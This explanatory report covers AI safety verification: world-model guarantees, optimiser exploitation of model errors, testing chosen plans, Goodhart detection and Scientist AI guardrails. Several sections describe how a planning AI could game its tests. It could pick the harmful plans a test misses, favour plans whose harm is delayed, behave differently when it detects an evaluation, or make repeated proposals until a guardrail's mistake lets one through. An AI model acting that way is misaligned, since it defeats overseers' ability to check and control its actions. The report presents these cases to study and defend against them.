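Suppose an AI controls the tank's valve and has to raise the pressure from 4 bar to 7. The specification requires the pressure to stay at or above 2 bar. The world model fitted to the logs predicts 7 bar after any opening. The AI proposes opening the valve, and the verifier correctly proves that this plan meets the specification in the model. When the AI opens the valve, the pressure falls to 1 bar and the equipment breaks. The proof is valid, but it applies only to the model and not to the real tank.

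Real systems have failed in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if researchers succeeded in building it. This report adds the tank examples for illustration.

| Level | World model | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
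| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A controller trained directly on the logs |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network fitted to the logs |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed | A program that proposes explanations of the pressure, including the engineers' own |
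| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | An equation for the valve that engineers have checked |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be faithful simplifications of physical laws | Gas-flow equations derived from physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the controller never orders an opening when its gauge reads below 5 bar |

Level 5 is less safe than it sounds because, without a world model, the verifier can check only what the AI does with its inputs, not what happens in the world as a result. If the gauge is broken, the controller can follow its rule and still break the equipment.

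A high level doesn't remove the need for experiments either. Experts can audit a wrong causal model and approve it. Even a perfect model of physics doesn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to learn from data.

### How much assurance is left after 1,000 steps?

The paper gives a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

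(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. With an error chance of 0.001 per step, the guarantee is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and about 37% for 1,000. The plan may be much safer than that, because many errors are harmless, but the proof doesn't support a stronger claim.

Keeping the guarantee at 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300,000 test steps without an error, and those steps would have to resemble the ones in the plan.

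Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving the AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. A hundred approvals of 10 steps each still add up to 1,000 steps, so this helps only if the checks in between find errors before they cause harm. They also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is inaccurate. A backup controller should be ready to take over, because switching off the main controller without a replacement can be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car.

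### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to this objection. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. For example, a model might list a person's possible responses, much as Yang and colleagues' model lists possible next states, and the verifier would have to show that the plan is safe for all of them. But if the list is broad enough to be sure of containing the true response, there may be no plan the verifier can approve.

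They also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, and that this would require the world to be predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can check. An AI can also cause a disaster by misunderstanding something, which doesn't require an accurate model.

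The remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right, and it helps experimenters, because once a belief is written down they can look for a small action whose result could contradict it.

However, some of the beliefs will be untestable. One of the paper's examples is a "climate agent" that designs geoengineering and verifies that it will stabilise the climate. The proof would depend on a climate model's predictions about the effects of injecting particles for years, which no small experiment can check.

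### Developments since 2024

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research priorities and says they remain hard to construct.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the verifier is limited too, because no finite formal verifier can recognise every case that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough, however much computing power it has. A verifier can still guard against unsafe plans by rejecting whatever it can't prove compliant, but it will then reject some safe plans as well.

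The largest practical effort, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, has changed direction. The British funding body launched it in 2024 under Dalrymple, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because general AI systems were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway.

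In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA has moved the £18 million for that phase into general tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, a sensible place to start partly because people wrote the rules that software follows, while nobody has a complete list of the rules for a city or a human body.

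Ammann expects AI to do more and more of the proving. Trust will then depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to check those carefully. The plan includes tools for comparing new observations with the model while a system runs.

### Why the best-looking plan is often overrated

In the tank example, the AI chose an action that was not in the logs. It had been told to reach 7 bar, which looked possible only because of the model's error. This is model exploitation, which requires no bad intention and can happen even when the model's errors are purely random.

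Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average prediction is close to 0, but the highest of the 100 is about 2.5 on average. If an optimiser picks the action with the highest prediction, the model will therefore have overestimated that action's value by about 2.5 on average. With a million such actions, the overestimate would be about 4.9.

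A team that checks 20 actions at random will find that the model's errors average about 0 and are typically about 1 in size. That describes the model accurately, but it greatly understates the error on the action the optimiser will choose.

Searching with an imperfect model can still be worthwhile if some actions are better than others. If the true values and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 actions has a predicted value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead, its predicted value is about 7.9 and its true value is about 0.8.

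A team that knew these standard deviations could scale down the prediction to correct for the search. In practice, a model's errors are usually much larger for some actions than for others. Suppose 90 familiar actions have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 10 unfamiliar ones have errors with a standard deviation of 3. If all 100 are worth 0, the optimiser will choose an unfamiliar action more than 99% of the time, and its predicted value will average about 4.6. Collecting enough data to perfect the model's predictions for the familiar actions would barely change this.

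Yu and colleagues warn that better average accuracy doesn't prevent catastrophic failures at the points an optimiser selects. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* notes that errors can also come from faulty observations, the evaluation of plans or the execution of an action.

### Testing the chosen plan

The remedy is to let the optimiser choose a plan, carry it out in the real world, and report the difference between its predicted and real value, which Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap. In the example with 100 equal actions, the gap is about 2.5. The team needs a new measurement for each new search, since a stronger optimiser or a longer list of actions can widen the gap even if the model stays the same. An error bound calibrated on ordinary actions, as in *Dual-Frontier*'s rule for accepting a change, doesn't cover a plan the optimiser chose.

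The team can then correct the model and search again. The next-best action in the example has a predicted value of about 2.1, and its actual value will also be lower than predicted. A team that needs an action with a value of at least 1 will have to test about 16 actions before all the remaining predictions are below 1. It will need fewer tests if it also uses each result to correct the predictions for similar actions.

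Choosing among noisy test results causes the same problem. If all the actions are worth 0 and each of the 16 tests has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best result will still be about 0.9. The team should therefore repeat the winning test and report only the new result.

These tests can be more dangerous than random ones, since the optimiser may have chosen the plan because the model misses a hazard. The team should start with a small version of the plan and use a safety rule that doesn't depend on the model. For the tank, that rule could be an independent switch that closes the valve when the pressure falls to 3 bar.

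The belief that a test is isolated is also a prediction about the world, so testers have to verify it before relying on it. If someone has misconfigured an evaluation, an AI that the testers believe is isolated may be able to reach real systems.

### Plans shaped by the test

A test becomes less informative when plans are selected for passing it, which can happen simply because an AI keeps proposing plans until one passes. Suppose 90 of every 100 plans it proposes are harmful, and the test catches 95% of the harmful plans and passes all the good ones. On average, 10 good plans and 4.5 harmful ones would pass, so the chance that the accepted plan is harmful is 31%.

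The test may miss a much larger share of harmful plans if the planner can predict it. The 95% figure assumes that plans are drawn at random, which is no longer true. If the planner's goal conflicts with the test, it can search among the 5% of harmful plans that the test misses. Small experiments are vulnerable to this because their limits are known. A plan can look harmless in a short, small trial if its harm appears only later or at a larger scale. Fialuridine's delayed harm was an accident, but a planner that gains from approval could favour plans whose harm is delayed.

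Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system might recognise a test by features that don't occur in normal use. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that there is evidence that AI systems can now detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour.

One response is to check plans against requirements that the planner didn't optimise for. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* compares this to testing a model on held-out data. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to fail once it becomes a target. If an AI has to put a hot coffee on someone's desk within five minutes, the people checking its plan might also ask whether it uses the kitchen kettle, makes no loud noise and leaves the number of people in the house unchanged. A plan that fails these checks probably exploits a flaw in the stated goal.

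The essay acknowledges two weaknesses. People may keep rewording the goal until a plan passes, which makes the held-out requirements part of the target. A planner that knows about the check may also try to get around it.

It proposes giving the AI a conditional goal of pursuing the task if the task is correctly specified and shutting down otherwise. To find out which applies, the AI simulates a planner that doesn't know about the check and sees whether the planner's plan passes. The AI should then have no reason to rig the result, just as a patient has no reason to falsify a medical test that will determine their treatment. A commenter doubts this because an AI that prefers one outcome might still try to influence the result. The proposal also fails if the simulated planner can work out that it is being checked.

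More simply, testers can require the AI to commit to a plan before they choose the test's size, timing and measurements, some of which they can pick at random. They can also count the rejected plans, since an approval after 500 rejections is weaker evidence than an approval on the first attempt.

### A predictor with no stake in the result

These precautions still leave a problem if the planner also supplies the predictions. A planner that optimizes for approval could understate the harm its plan will do. The obvious response is to get the predictions from a separate system whose objective doesn't depend on whether the plan is approved.

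*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It pursues no goals in the world. One proposed use is as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action if the predicted probability of harm is too high.

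The 2026 paper describes training the predictor on data that would separate established facts from things people have said. A web page claiming that a drug is safe would enter the data as "this page claims that the drug is safe", and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating people, including their motives for misleading others.

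The predictor would also learn only from a fixed dataset. Nobody would reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after it gives an answer. If its predictions affected its later rewards, training could favour answers that steer events.

A prediction can still influence the event it describes. If a trusted AI says that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it says that the bank is sound, they may leave their money there and the bank may survive. Either forecast could prove accurate, so accuracy is not enough to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues treat releasing a forecast as an intervention, written with the same "do" as any other action, and have separate code choose between forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit.

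Training might still produce a predictor with a hidden goal by chance. The paper limits the probability of this to

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that perform equally well at the training task, before any training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

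*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk by Bengio on the same research, uses Go to explain why R should be small. If only one move in 100 is good and winning takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Serious deception would similarly require many coordinated wrong answers. But a trained predictor doesn't answer at random, so the size of C matters a great deal. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards the predictor for its effects on the world. That is plausible, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this property is difficult to test from the predictor's behaviour.

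### Is an honest predictor enough?

An honest predictor can still be wrong. The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues covers coordinated deception by the predictor but not honest mistakes. It also measures safety against the best conclusions the data support, which may differ from the truth. They call it "a separate, credible question" whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard.

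In the tank example, an honest predictor with only the logs might give equal weight to the fitted model and the true one. It would then report a 50% chance that opening the valve at 4 bar will break the equipment, and a guardrail would block the action. This is much better than the false proof. But if the predictor's hypotheses don't include the true model, it may honestly report that opening the valve is safe.

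The predictor may also have learned something that it doesn't report. Getting an AI to reveal what it has learned is called "eliciting latent knowledge", the ELK in the title of Bengio's talk. Bengio doesn't claim to have solved this problem, but he argues that with enough data and computing power the predictor's confident answers will be trustworthy, and that people can stay safe by refusing any action it is unsure about.

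Using a separate predictor also doesn't stop the planner from exploiting the predictor's errors. Suppose every plan that an agent can propose has a 5% chance of serious harm, and the guardrail allows at most 1%. The predictor is honest but makes mistakes, and it underestimates the risk of one plan in 200 by enough for the guardrail to approve it. The guardrail will probably block a single proposal, but if the agent can make 1,000 proposals, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. When asked about guardrails after his talk, Bengio agreed that developers would also have to design the agents not to exploit weaknesses in the predictor. The 2026 paper leaves both deliberately misleading questions and the safety of complete agents to other work.

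Separating the predictor from the planner therefore helps but isn't enough. The planner also shouldn't choose the test or measure its result, and the testers need to try the approved plan on a small scale to find the errors that the search selected.

Scientist AI could help design those experiments, since its theories will sometimes predict different results for the same small action. The 2026 paper would add the result to a larger dataset as an ordinary observation for a later version of the predictor to learn from, rather than let Scientist AI learn directly from the outcome. Until then, an agent that keeps searching against the old version can find the same mistake again, so the guardrail needs a separate list of actions that have already failed in reality.
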